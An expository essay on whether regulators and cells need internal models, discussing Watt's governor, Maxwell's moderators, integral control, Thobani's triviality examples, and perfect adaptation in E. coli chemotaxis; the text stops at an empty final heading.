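A steam engine slows down when the machines it drives need more power, and speeds up when someone disconnects one. Watt's governor reduces these changes in speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

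Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that a programmer might design. It would measure the speed, compare it with the target, measure the steam pressure, calculate a new valve setting, adjust the valve and start again, passing representations from one step to the next. Watt's governor has no separate steps, because the engine's speed changes the angle of the arms at the same time as the angle changes the speed. Van Gelder thought the right way to describe this was with equations for quantities that continuously affect one another, and that the idea of one thing standing for another was too simple. He proposed the governor as a "landmark for models of cognition".

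Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), argues that the angle of the arms does stand for the speed of the engine. His account of representation has three parts: the thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on the information. In the governor these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the steam valve. Watt needed the arms because a speed can't move a valve directly. The arms turn the speed into an angle, which the linkage can use to move the valve.

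Van Gelder had already given several arguments against this reading. One was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that they do describe how the arm angle follows the speed and how the valve depends on the angle, which amounts to describing a representation without using the word. Van Gelder also denied that the angle and the speed are properly correlated, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. Bechtel replies that a representation can be late, or even wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he argues that a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks, because its job is to signal them.

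The lag is also less damaging than van Gelder supposed because anyone who knows the arms' angle, how fast it is changing and how fast that rate is changing can calculate the engine's exact speed from the arms' equation of motion. But the valve responds only to the angle, so it acts on a slightly outdated speed.

Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the angle and the speed determine each other all the time. Bechtel replies that one thing can stand for another while the two are coupled, and he seems to be right. A compass still shows a ship's heading when the helmsman steers by it, even though every turn of the wheel changes the heading and therefore the reading.

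In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a psychology blogger who had written favourably about van Gelder's argument had come to think that Bechtel might have a point. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that researchers who reject representation have given too much weight to intuitions about very simple systems such as the governor. He suggests that they think instead about analog computers, such as the MONIAC, which calculates with flowing water. In a 1998 article, van Gelder left the question of how far minds are dynamical systems to long-term research in cognitive science.

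Bechtel calls the governor's representation very low-level and says it isn't a particularly interesting case. Kennaway could accept that the governor has such a representation without changing his mind about models, because the angle of the arms, like a thermostat's temperature reading, gives the present value of the controlled quantity. It contains no rule for what that quantity, or anything else, will do next.

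### Why the engine slows down under load

Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about whether the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed, which belongs to the plant. The internal model principle concerns the disturbance, which here is the load from the machines. The arms have a limitation in how they deal with that load.

At a steady speed, the arms settle where the outward swing of the balls balances their weight. The angle θ between the arms and the spindle then satisfies

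cos θ = g / (lω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Each angle belongs to exactly one speed. Suppose that the arms are 30 cm long and that the usual load needs the valve opening that they give at 45°. The spindle then turns about 65 times a minute. If a heavier load needs the wider opening that goes with 40°, the arms have to stay at 40°, and they can do so only if the spindle slows to about 62 turns a minute. The engine therefore stays a little slow for as long as the extra load is there. Engineers call this *droop*, and it has the same cause as the cold room under proportional control.

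The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), gave a general formula for it. Let P be the driving power and R the resistance, V the normal speed, and F the strength with which the regulator reacts to each unit of deviation from V. The machine's final speed is then

V + (P − R)/F

The speed equals V only when the driving power and the resistance happen to match. Any lasting change in either changes the speed permanently. Following the engineer Siemens, Maxwell thought such devices should be called moderators rather than governors, and he listed Watt's invention among them.

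Kennaway sets nearly the same problem as an exercise. A controller with gain c acts on a quantity that changes at the rate k × output + d, where d is the disturbance. If d is constant, the quantity settles at a distance of d/(ck) from the target. So his standard example has a permanent error, which a higher gain shrinks but never removes. When he says that such controllers work, he must mean that they keep the quantity close enough to the target.

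Maxwell also described a limit to raising the gain. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable strength. As he increased the strength, the machine recovered from disturbances faster, but beyond a certain point the governor started to make a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

A true governor, in Maxwell's sense, also has a separate moving piece that works a brake or a valve. The force that comes from the deviation in speed acts on this piece. It keeps moving in the direction that increases the resistance while the machine runs too fast, and moves the other way while the machine runs too slowly. The piece can rest only at the normal speed, so the machine returns to that speed whatever the load, within the limits of the machine. This is integral action, because the position of the piece is the accumulated total of the deviations in speed.

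The most instructive of these designs, by the French physicist Foucault, closely resembles Watt's. In Watt's governor, the depth of the balls below their pivot is g/ω², so each depth requires a different speed. Foucault added weights and levers that partly support the balls, so that the net downward force on them is proportional to their depth. The depth then cancels out of the equation, and the balls balance at the same speed at every depth. Maxwell writes that in all governors of this class, the moving piece is in equilibrium in every position at the normal speed.

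The two designs behave differently when an outside motor turns the spindle at exactly the target speed and the arms are pushed to different angles. Watt's arms always return to the same angle, while Foucault's balls stay wherever the last push left them. Foucault's balls therefore follow the rule "stays the same", which is also the rule that generates a constant load. This is the copy that the linear theorem requires, and Watt's governor droops because it lacks one. Maxwell understood the difference about a century before the theorem, which established that every linear design that removes the error robustly must contain the copy.

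Whether a device has the right copy also depends on which quantity one wants to control. Jenkin's governor needed friction from a thick liquid to stop it oscillating. Maxwell's equations show that, with this friction, the speed still returns exactly to normal after a change in load, but an error in the machine's position remains. A clock driven by the machine would return to the right rate but stay fast or slow by a fixed amount that depends on the load. In Maxwell's terms, the device is a governor of the speed but only a moderator of the clock's time. Without the friction, the equations would give the right time as well, but the governor would be unstable.

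### What the running total can tell apart

Kennaway says that cruise controls typically use nothing more complicated than proportional or PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, and that PID controllers contain no models. But the integral term of a PID controller is a running total of the error. According to the linear theorem, that total is an internal model of a constant disturbance, so which side is right depends on what the total represents.

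In the heated room with u = 2e + ∫e, the total settles at the power needed to hold 20 °C, which is

a(20 − T_out)/b

where a is the leak through the walls, normally 0.1, and b is the warming effect of one unit of power, normally 0.5.

| Situation | Total after the room settles |
|---|---|
| 0 °C outside | 4 |
| −10 °C outside | 6 |
| −20 °C outside | 8 |
| 0 °C outside, walls leak twice as fast | 8 |
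| 0 °C outside, heater gives half as much warmth per unit | 8 |
| 10 °C outside, a fan removes enough heat to cool the room by 1 °C an hour | 4 |

If a house never changed, anyone who knew the house could work out the weather from the controller's total. If the house can change, a total of 8 might mean bitter cold, poorly insulated walls or a failing heater. The controller therefore stores a constant demand for heat, which doesn't by itself describe the weather.

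The theorem allows for this. If we count the leak as part of the environment, detectability fails, as it did for the factory sign when the crews alternated. In steady conditions, Wonham's remedy of merging states leaves only one variable, the heat the room needs. That variable follows the rule of staying constant, and the controller contains a faithful copy of that rule.

A fuller description would be useful as soon as something else changed. Suppose the total is 8 and the owner turns the target up from 20 °C to 22 °C. If the total was 8 because the outdoor temperature was −20 °C, the room now needs 8.4 units. If it was 8 because the walls were leaky and the outdoor temperature was 0 °C, the room needs 8.8. A controller that knew the cause could set the right power immediately. The integral controller has to accumulate error again until its total reaches the right value, and it follows the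 same rule in either case.

The integral controller is no better at anticipating the weather. If the outdoor temperature suddenly drops from 0 °C to −10 °C, the total has to rise from 4 to 6, but it can rise only while the room is too cold. About an hour and a half after the drop, the room is 0.6 °C below its target and the total has reached only 4.7. After several more hours the room is back at 20 °C. Kennaway's claim that controllers can work without predicting disturbances holds here, even though this controller satisfies the theorem.

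The theorem's defenders can still argue that the controller must contain a part that can hold any of a range of values. The total can do this, but the switch of the on-off thermostat and the arms of Watt's governor at their target speed cannot. Kennaway may call the total a trivial model, one number standing for another. His definition supports this objection, because it requires a model to have signals that relate to one another as things in the world do, and the total is only one signal.

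The daily cycle makes Kennaway's position harder to defend. When the outdoor temperature follows a 24-hour sine wave, the theorem requires the controller to contain an oscillator, which stores two numbers. Each number changes at a rate set by the other. The outdoor temperature's distance from its average and its rate of change are related in the same way, and an engineer chose the oscillator's 24-hour period so that the two pairs would match. The oscillator therefore fully meets Kennaway's definition of a model. If "control" means bringing the error robustly to zero, his claim that control doesn't inherently require a model is false for this task.

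The view still holds for control that is good but not perfect. Without the oscillator, the room's temperature drifts by a quarter of a degree. Few people would notice that, and Kennaway can fairly ask why anyone would build a more complicated thermostat to remove it.

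## The objection that the theorem's "model" is too easy to have

Kennaway denies that control needs a model. Thobani, in a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, instead objects to how the internal model principle defines a model, and does not dispute the proof. He describes objects that nobody would normally credit with a model, and shows that they have one by the theorem's definition.

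Philosophers call this a *triviality argument*, an objection that a definition covers far too much. For example, if a chair is anything that can support a sitting person, then boulders, horses and floors are chairs. According to Thobani, one can respond to such an argument by rejecting the definition, giving up the concept, or accepting that the concept applies much more widely than people thought. Virgo and colleagues took the third option when they accepted that a doorstop has a trivial model. Thobani rejects the definition because he thinks a better one is available.

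Under the theorem's definition, a controller contains a model of its environment if it runs by a rule of its own and each state of the environment corresponds to a different controller state. Thobani concentrates on this definition because it is stricter than Conant and Ashby's, so if it is too permissive, theirs must be too.

### A spring that follows the ground

Thobani's first example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over bumpy ground. The environment is the ground under the front wheel, and its state consists of its height H and the change in height by the next moment, ΔH. The plant is the frame, and its state is how much it is moving up or down. The controller is the spring, and its state consists of its length and the change in that length. The bicycle is on target when the frame isn't moving up or down, which Thobani stipulates happens exactly when the ground is level.

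The ground follows this rule:

H(t + 1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t + 1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise

If the ground first rises by 4 cm, it next rises by 2 cm, then by 1 cm, and so on. After the first rise of less than 0.1 cm, it stays level, just under 8 cm above where it started.

Thobani also assumes that higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so that each height of the ground gives the spring a different length. He can then go through the theorem's conditions:

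- Internal stability holds because the state of the ground determines the states of the spring and the frame.
- Perfect regulation holds because the ground levels out and the frame then stops moving.
- Detectability holds because anyone who knew the spring's successive lengths could work out the ground's initial height and slope.
- Error feedback holds if the "error" is the change in the force on the spring. On level ground this change is zero, and the spring keeps its length.

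The spring therefore contains a model of the ground by the theorem's definition. Thobani argues that this is not really a model, for two reasons. First, the spring matches the ground only because the ground pushes on it, and nothing uses the match to predict anything. Second, the spring has information about the ground only while the ground is pushing. A rider who knew which spring length went with which ground height could read the present height off the spring, but not what the ground will do next.

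The physics of the example is doubtful. A real front spring carries about the same share of the rider's weight on any level ground, so once the frame has followed the wheel up, the spring is as long at 8 cm as it was at 0 cm, and detectability fails. An outdoor thermometer would be a better example for Thobani. If we ignore its lag, its column has a different length at each temperature and stays still when the temperature is constant.

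A more serious weakness is that the spring doesn't regulate anything. A bicycle with a solid fork also stops moving up and down when the ground levels out, so by Thobani's standard it does just as well. The halving rule matters only before the bicycle reaches the target, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that period. Once the bicycle is at the target, the ground follows the much simpler rule "stays the same".

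Whether the spring receives no input on level ground also depends on what we count as its input. The change in the force is zero there, but the force isn't. If the rider lifts the front wheel, the spring jumps back to its full length. The version of the theorem by Baltieri and colleagues excludes the spring if we count the force as its input, because their controller must do the same thing next whatever input it receives while on target.

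Thobani expects defenders of the theorem to propose an amendment requiring that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. He replies that people who cite the theorem as support for models in the brain would then have to check whether the brain meets this condition. His second example is meant to show that even the amendment isn't enough.

### A rock that mirrors the waves

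The object in this example has two parts. One is a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states without repeating any and is unaffected by the environment. The other is an unchanging trace of how the environment started, such as a scratch that the first event left on a stone.

Thobani's object is a rock by the sea. Waves arrive at regular times and are alternately high and low. Radioactive decay in the rock serves as the clock. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, out of reach of all later waves. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays.

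| Wave | If the first wave was high | If the first wave was low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | high, rock on the beach: group A | low, rock on the seabed: group B |
| 1 | low, rock on the beach: group B | high, rock on the seabed: group A |
| 2 | high, rock on the beach: group A | low, rock on the seabed: group B |
| 3 | low, rock on the beach: group B | high, rock on the seabed: group A |

The rock's state consists of its clock reading and its location. Thobani puts every state that occurs with a high wave in group A and every state that occurs with a low wave in group B. The rock then alternates between A and B in step with the waves, although no wave has touched it since the first. Each wave height corresponds to a different group, so the rock meets both parts of the definition.

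The recipe works for any environment that follows a fixed rule, as long as each possible starting state leaves a different trace. The trace gives the starting state and the clock gives the number of steps since, which together determine the environment's present state. If we group the object's states by the environment state they accompany, the groups succeed one another exactly as the environment's states do.

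Thobani took this construction from a dispute about computers and minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton, meaning a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have one. Putnam's example was an automaton that alternates between states A and B. He divided seven minutes of an object's existence into seven stages and grouped the odd-numbered stages as A and the even-numbered ones as B. Under this grouping, the object goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

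Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam had matched only one run. A system that really implements the automaton would go from A to B however it reached A, and would also follow the rule for states that never came up during those seven minutes. Chalmers then showed that any system with a clock and a "dial", a part that stays wherever someone sets it, meets these demands and so implements every automaton that takes no input. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial provides the missing states.

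Thobani's trace is a dial that the environment sets. Like Thobani, Chalmers kept the concept and looked for a stricter account of it, under which a physical system would have to meet a strong constraint to implement an automaton.

### Does the rock regulate anything?

The waves would do the same if the rock weren't there, so the rock doesn't regulate anything in any ordinary sense. Someone could still apply the theorem by choosing the combinations in the table as the target (high waves with group A and low waves with group B). The rock and the sea are always on this target.

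They fail a different part of the condition. Wonham requires the system to end up on target wherever it starts, and Baltieri and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of regulation. If a child carries the rock from the beach down to the seabed between two waves, then from then on the rock is in group B at every high wave and in group A at every low one, and nothing corrects the mismatch.

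Thobani can accept all this, because he claims only that the rock satisfies the theorem's definition of a model, not that it satisfies the theorem's conditions. A proof that every good swimmer has lungs could be correct, but we would learn little about swimming from it, since cows have lungs too. Similarly, a proof that a brain has something a rock also has is poor evidence that the brain simulates possible futures, the conclusion Seligman and his co-authors wanted to draw from these theorems. The objection therefore succeeds against people who take only the word "model" from the theorem, but it is weaker against an engineer, who also knows how the controller's parts connect and which of them drives the heater.

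### Who chose the groups?

Thobani defined groups A and B by looking at the sea, which seems like cheating. Could we block the example by forbidding such groups?

The explanation of the theorem that preceded the Dovetail essay points out that the detectability condition may force us to merge environment states, but no condition requires us to merge controller states. If we don't merge its states, the rock fails because its clock never repeats a reading. A high wave then occurs with infinitely many different rock states, so no function maps waves to rock states.

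However, we can't forbid all grouping, because every description of a device groups its states. For example, "the switch is on" covers many different arrangements of atoms. Allowing only natural groups isn't easy either, since Chalmers doubts that anyone can objectively distinguish them from unnatural ones.

A milder rule would allow a group only if someone could recognise it by examining the device alone. Thobani thinks the rock would generally fail this test too. To read the wave's height from the rock, a person would need a list of all the clock readings in each group. The list would be infinitely long unless the states in a group had something else in common.

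In his own example, though, they do. The rock is in group A if it is on the beach at an even-numbered wave or on the seabed at an odd-numbered one. Anyone with a good radiation detector and a record of the rock's initial activity could check this without seeing the sea, and could work out whether tomorrow's noon wave will be high. The milder rule therefore doesn't exclude this rock, though it would exclude one beside waves with a long, irregular pattern.

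A better reason to deny that the rock contains a model of the sea is that the same rock could be matched to a different sea. If the waves cycled through three heights and the rock had a third place to end up, an observer could sort the same clock readings by threes instead of twos, with no change in the radioactive decay. The match to the waves' rhythm therefore comes from the observer's sorting, and the rock provides only a way to count.

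Sorting a controller's states differently cannot make a badly built one work. If the oscillator has a 25-hour period, the heated room's temperature still swings slightly, because the heater responds to the oscillator's actual output, and the wiring between them determines what each state does.

This is close to Thobani's proposed remedy, which requires a model to be a stand-in whose predictions an agent or controller can use. Whether something is a model then depends partly on what uses it. Thobani expects opposition from enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its surroundings. Some of them hold that the organism's own dynamics, including its actions, are the model. He replies that they will need another way to keep the notion of a model from becoming trivial. He calls his remedy an initial suggestion and hopes someone will prove a new principle about when an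 agent needs a model in this stronger sense.

### Two clocks in different towns

Alfred Harwood's 2025 Dovetail essay on improving the internal model principle gives a simpler example. Two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, both show the right time. Each reading of one corresponds to exactly one reading of the other, and both advance by the same rule, so each clock is a model of the other by the theorem's definition.

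Harwood objects that a model needs a causal link to what it models, and he thinks the theorem can't provide one because its controller has to be autonomous. The objection is based on a case of two correlated clocks, one in Brighton and one in Aberystwyth. If someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock or throws a hammer at it, the Aberystwyth clock carries on as before, so the correlation doesn't survive the intervention.

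Harwood is right about the clocks but, I think, wrong about regulators. The theorem requires a controller to be autonomous only while it is on target. If the factory suddenly skips a shift, the error-driven sign at the gate corrects itself at the next change. The clocks have no connection that would correct them, so if they start ten minutes apart, they stay ten minutes apart. Like the rock and the sea, they fail the requirement to reach the target from any starting point. Harwood's version of the theorem leaves out this requirement because it assumes that the system is already in a good state and stays there.

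### Use, running offline and intervention

These examples suggest three tests for real controllers. The first, *use*, is whether the part that copies the environment drives the action that makes the controller succeed. The second, *running offline*, is whether the part keeps reproducing the environment's behaviour after its input stops. The third, *intervention*, is whether the part readjusts when someone alters the environment.

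| Device | Use | Running offline | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension spring | doubtful | no | yes |
| Rock on the beach | no | yes | no |
| Clock in another town | no | yes | no |
| Integrator | yes | yes, in steady weather | yes |
| Daily oscillator | yes | yes, through the daily cycle | yes |

The spring is a doubtful case for the first test because its length does affect the force on the frame. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, describes a way to decide such cases, which he takes from the philosopher William Ramsey. If a physiologist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, the representations would add nothing to the explanation. The spring fails by the same standard, because we can explain the smooth ride by the spring's stiffness and the friction that damps it, without mentioning that each length corresponds to a height of the ground.

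Suppose we test the integrator offline by fixing its error input at zero while the room is at 20 °C and the outside temperature is a steady 0 °C. The running total stays at 4, so the heater keeps supplying 4 units and the room stays at 20 °C. If the outside temperature then drops to −10 °C, the total doesn't change and the room cools towards 10 °C.

The integrator passes the offline test, but passing is easy because anything that doesn't change reproduces the rule "stays the same", including a pencil mark on the wall. The integrator differs from the mark in that feedback sets its value and that value drives the heater. The offline test gives little reason to disagree if Thobani wants to say that the integrator hardly deserves to be called a model.

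The daily oscillator does much better. Suppose the same person tampers with the input after the controller has settled to a daily swing of 5 °C either side of 0 °C. The heater's power keeps rising and falling at the right times, and the room stays at 20 °C. If the heater supplied a constant 4 units instead, the room would swing by about 1.8 °C either side of 20 °C.

This looks like prediction in the sense that Thobani requires. The oscillator's present state determines the heater's power at every later hour, that power matches what the room will need as the weather changes, and the room stays on target because of the match. Thobani allows in a footnote that some systems that satisfy the theorem's definition also have genuine models, and the oscillator seems to be one of them. The linear theorem shows that every controller that robustly removes a daily swing must contain such an oscillator,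 so the theorem still offers some evidence for models in the stronger sense, even though his objection rules out inferring them from the definition alone.

### How detached does a model have to be?

Philosophers have long asked for something like the offline test. Thobani cites Rick Grush, who wrote in 1997 about models that can run without outside influence, and Paweł Gładziejewski, who called this property "detachability" in 2016. Baltieri and colleagues connect the idea to the theorem's requirement that the controller be autonomous on target.

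Thobani points out that a regulator never becomes completely detached, because the error signal returns as soon as the controller goes wrong. He doesn't count this against the regulator and, citing a 2023 article by Rosa Cao and Jared Warren, suggests that a weaker degree of detachment might be enough for an internal model. Complete detachment would also conflict with the test of intervention. Nothing in Brighton affects the clock in Aberystwyth, so the clock can run offline but can't respond to the hammer. A controller with error feedback can run on its own until it goes wrong, and then respond to the environment.

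We can measure the degree by how long the copy stays useful after it loses its input. The spring is useless as soon as the wheel leaves the ground, but the oscillator stays useful for longer. Suppose its natural period is 25 hours. While the thermometer is connected, the error keeps pulling the oscillator back into step. If the error input is then held at zero, the oscillator falls behind by almost an hour a day. For about four days, the room's temperature still swings less than it would with constant heating. For more than two weeks after that, it swings more, because the heat comes at the wrong time of day.

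Running offline in this way doesn't require a mind. Morgan argues that representations with the same structure as the things they represent occur even in plants, and that people overlook this because they confuse such representations with the mental models used in memory and imagination. A plant's daily clock closely resembles the oscillator. It keeps roughly accurate time for days in constant darkness, and light resets it.

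Many people who believe in internal models expect more of a model than this. Thobani quotes the neuroscientists Daniel McNamee and Daniel Wolpert, who say a model allows an organism to consider the consequences of its actions without carrying them out. The oscillator doesn't allow this, because it runs forwards at a single speed and contains no model of the room. Nobody could use it to work out how cold the bedroom would be by morning with the heating off.

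## Evidence from bacteria and engineered cells

Engineers designed almost every controller considered so far, and most of them knew that an integrator removes a steady error, so the integrators in their designs are weak evidence that regulation requires integrators. Bacteria are a fairer test because nobody designed their chemistry. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* returns to its normal behaviour so precisely after a change in its surroundings that the internal model principle should apply to it.

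### How a bacterium gets used to food

*E. coli* swims in smooth runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, suddenly rises everywhere in the water, the bacterium tumbles less often. Some minutes later it returns to its original tumbling rate, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this *perfect adaptation*. In control terms it is perfect regulation, with the attractant as the disturbance and the deviation from the original tumbling rate as the error.

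The tumbling signal starts at the cell's receptors, which are either active or inactive. Active receptors set off a chain of reactions that makes the cell tumble. Attractant lowers the chance that a receptor is active, and methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptor, raise it. The enzyme CheR attaches these tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. Activity drops as soon as attractant arrives, then recovers over minutes because both enzymes work slowly.

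Biochemists had already traced adaptation to the tags, but the early mathematical models reproduced it only if the reaction rates had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. Their central assumption is that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version, only tagged receptors can be active and CheR always works at full speed. The number of tagged receptors, M, then obeys

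dM/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A)

where A is the number of active receptors, V_R is CheR's speed, V_B is CheB's top speed, and K is the number of active receptors at which CheB reaches half that speed. M stops changing only when

A = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The concentration of attractant doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity always returns to the same value.

Suppose CheR attaches 1,000 tags a minute, CheB can remove up to 3,000 a minute, and K is 2,000. Then 1,000 receptors are active at rest, and if half the tagged receptors are active, 2,000 are tagged. When attractant cuts the active share to a quarter, the number of active receptors falls to 500. CheB now removes only 600 tags a minute, so the number of tagged receptors, M, rises by 400 a minute at first. M keeps rising until 4,000 receptors are tagged and 1,000 of them are active again.

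The integrator is the methylation level, M. Its rate of change depends only on the activity and is zero when the activity is at its resting value. M serves the same function as the running total in the heated room.

A small change in the chemistry would prevent full recovery. If CheR's speed were proportional to the number of untagged receptors, M would affect its own rate of change, as in a leaky integrator. With CheR's speed scaled to give the same resting activity of 1,000, the activity would recover only to about 795 after the same dose of attractant.

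### Changing the amounts of protein

Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller model, with several tagging sites on each receptor, by changing its parameters at random. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. They could change most of the rate constants one at a time by several orders of magnitude with little effect on the precision of adaptation. Adaptation time, however, varied a great deal.

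Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then did the corresponding experiment on living bacteria, varying the amounts of the network's proteins and measuring the response to attractant. The resting behaviour and the adaptation time changed strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not.

The formula for A explains this combination. Raising CheR's speed from 1,000 to 1,500 tags a minute doubles the resting activity to 2,000, and the cell then returns to 2,000 after every step in attractant. The formula also explains the older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, though all of them adapt. Barkai and Leibler's standard model has only about 200 CheR molecules in a cell, against 10,000 receptor complexes, so chance differences in the number of CheR molecules matter. Their model implies that tumbling frequency and adaptation speed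 should be correlated, and experimenters had already found that they are.

In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) linked the Barkai–Leibler model to control theory by identifying integral control in it. They argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control.

The principle constrained models of adaptation, though it did not lead biologists to a new molecule, because they knew about the tags before anyone applied the principle to them. If adaptation survives large changes in protein levels, the speed of tagging should depend on how active the receptors are and not separately on how many tags they carry. Older models broke this constraint. They also adapted by tagging receptors, but only at finely tuned rates, and Alon's experiment counts against them. Later models keep the constraint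 but change the details. In one common version, CheR prefers inactive receptors and CheB prefers active ones, so the rate still depends only on activity.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that adaptation is perfect, because the theorem doesn't guarantee an integrator in a cell that recovers only 98% of its activity. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues remark in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* that biologists generally took the precision of adaptation for granted and had made little effort to measure it. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023), exact adaptation may be extremely rare in living cells, and near-perfect adaptation may serve them just as well.

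### Sontag's theorem

The linear theorem also fits a bacterium badly because it assumes that the system is already divided into a plant and a controller, and that regulation survives arbitrary changes to the plant. A cell regulates itself, so it isn't obvious where to divide it. Sontag (2003) points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that this kind of robustness would also require *E. coli* to adapt even if the attractant acted directly on the motors by some extra route. That is hard to test, and tagging receptors couldn't correct the effect on the motors anyway, because CheR and CheB respond to the receptors, not the motors.

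Sontag drops both assumptions and replaces robustness with *signal detection*, meaning that a sudden change in the input always shows up in the output or in one of its rates of change. This excludes a device that gives the same output whatever happens. The condition also suits biology, because a bacterium has to notice food before getting used to it, whereas a designer of cruise control would like the driver never to notice a hill.

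For linear systems the argument takes a few lines of algebra. Write the output as y = (p/q)u, where u is the input, p and q are polynomials in s without common factors, and y is measured from its resting value. Divide q by p to get q = ap + b, where b is the remainder. Then

y = (1/a)·[u − (b/p)·y]

This describes a feedback loop in which y passes through a box b/p and comes back to oppose the input. If the system adapts to constant inputs, p must contain the factor s, because a constant has a pole at zero that p has to cancel. The feedback box therefore contains 1/s, an integrator driven by y. For example, s/(s + 1)² becomes

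y = [1/(s + 2)]·(u − y/s)

The nonlinear theorem reaches the same form without transforms. Suppose a system detects signals and adapts to every signal that some environment can generate. Suppose also that the environment keeps returning close to its earlier states, as constant and periodic ones do, and that the system meets two technical conditions, which Sontag calls quite strong for nonlinear systems. Then new variables z₁ and z₂ exist in which

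dz₁/dt = f₁(z₁, z₂) + u·g₁(z₁, z₂)

dz₂/dt = f₂(y, z₂)

and y depends only on z₁. The input doesn't enter the second equation. With y fixed at its resting value, z₂ runs on its own, and some function of it can reproduce every signal in the class. That part of the system is the internal model.

The new variables are mathematical and need not be the amount of any substance. Sontag works through a model of *E. coli* in which the integrator is a physical quantity, the total number of bound and unbound receptors, which changes at exactly the rate y. The integrator is obvious in this model, though not in other cells, and he remarks that this makes applying the theorem to the model pointless.

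### Circuits that adapt without feedback

Many cells contain an *incoherent feedforward loop*, in which an input promotes an output directly and suppresses it by a slower route. Bin and colleagues list examples that include the release of insulin in response to glucose. With all its constants set to 1, their simplest model is

dx/dt = u − x

dy/dt = u/x − y

The input u promotes both x and y, and x suppresses y. In steady conditions x equals u, so u/x is 1 and y is 1 whatever the input. If u jumps from 1 to 2, y rises to about 1.28 and then returns to 1. The circuit adapts perfectly without a feedback loop between x and y, since y has no effect on x.

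This looks like a counterexample to the principle. The reply is that Sontag's theorem covers the circuit and produces the missing integrator. Define z = y − log x, where log is the natural logarithm. Then

dz/dt = 1 − y

so z accumulates the error. When y is 1, z stays constant. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) puts the principle in these terms: under suitable assumptions, perfect adaptation implies integral feedback, "possibly after an appropriate nonlinear change of coordinates". It also describes engineered gene circuits that bear this out. Circuits with plain, memoryless negative feedback could not in general adapt, even at high gain, while incoherent feedforward circuits in effect did what an integrator does.

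The integrator z equals y − log x, which is not the concentration of any molecule in the cell. But z isn't arbitrary, unlike the groups of clock readings that made a rock match the waves. The integrator has to be a quantity that the input does not directly affect, and under the circuit's equations only z and functions of z qualify.

The feedforward circuit has an integrator only while nothing interferes with y. If an experimenter keeps adding the output protein so that y stays at 2, x doesn't change, because y doesn't act on it. In *E. coli*, by contrast, holding the receptors' activity at twice its resting level would make CheB remove tags faster than CheR attached them, and M would keep falling. The change of variables preserves the relation between input and output but not which part acts on which.

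As a result, the circuit corrects only for changes in its input, like the heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer. If the cell starts to break down the output protein twice as fast, y settles at 0.5 and stays there. The equation for z becomes dz/dt = 1 − 2y, so the hidden integrator's target has also moved to 0.5. If the cell instead makes a little x even without input, so that dx/dt = u + 0.1 − x, the circuit no longer adapts exactly, and y settles at 0.91 for an input of 1 and at 0.95 for an input of 2. The bacterium's integrator, by contrast, corrects for anything that changes the receptors' activity, as long as the enzymes that attach and remove the tags stay the same.

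A cell's response to a signal may not reveal which kind of circuit the cell has. Some systems respond identically when a signal rises from 1 to 2 and when it rises from 10 to 20. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* derives this behaviour for a bacterium with integral feedback, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, and notes that incoherent feedforward loops can show it too. In the circuit above, multiplying u by ten also multiplies x by ten, which leaves u/x unchanged.

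Researchers find both designs when they search without favoring either. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes a 2009 study in which Ma and colleagues enumerated all 19,683 ways that three proteins can activate or repress one another and themselves, and simulated each with 10,000 sets of parameters. Only 395 networks adapted robustly, by a standard that allowed small errors, and each had either negative feedback through a buffer protein or two paths with opposite effects on the output.

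In *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, Araujo and Liotta (2018) went beyond three proteins. They report that every network that robustly and perfectly adapts to a lasting change consists of just two kinds of module, which together generate every possible arrangement by which such a network can satisfy the internal model principle. But a biologist who knows only that a cell adapts to an input can't infer that the output feeds back on anything. That inference also requires the output to recover from disturbances that arrive by other routes.

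### An integrator built on purpose

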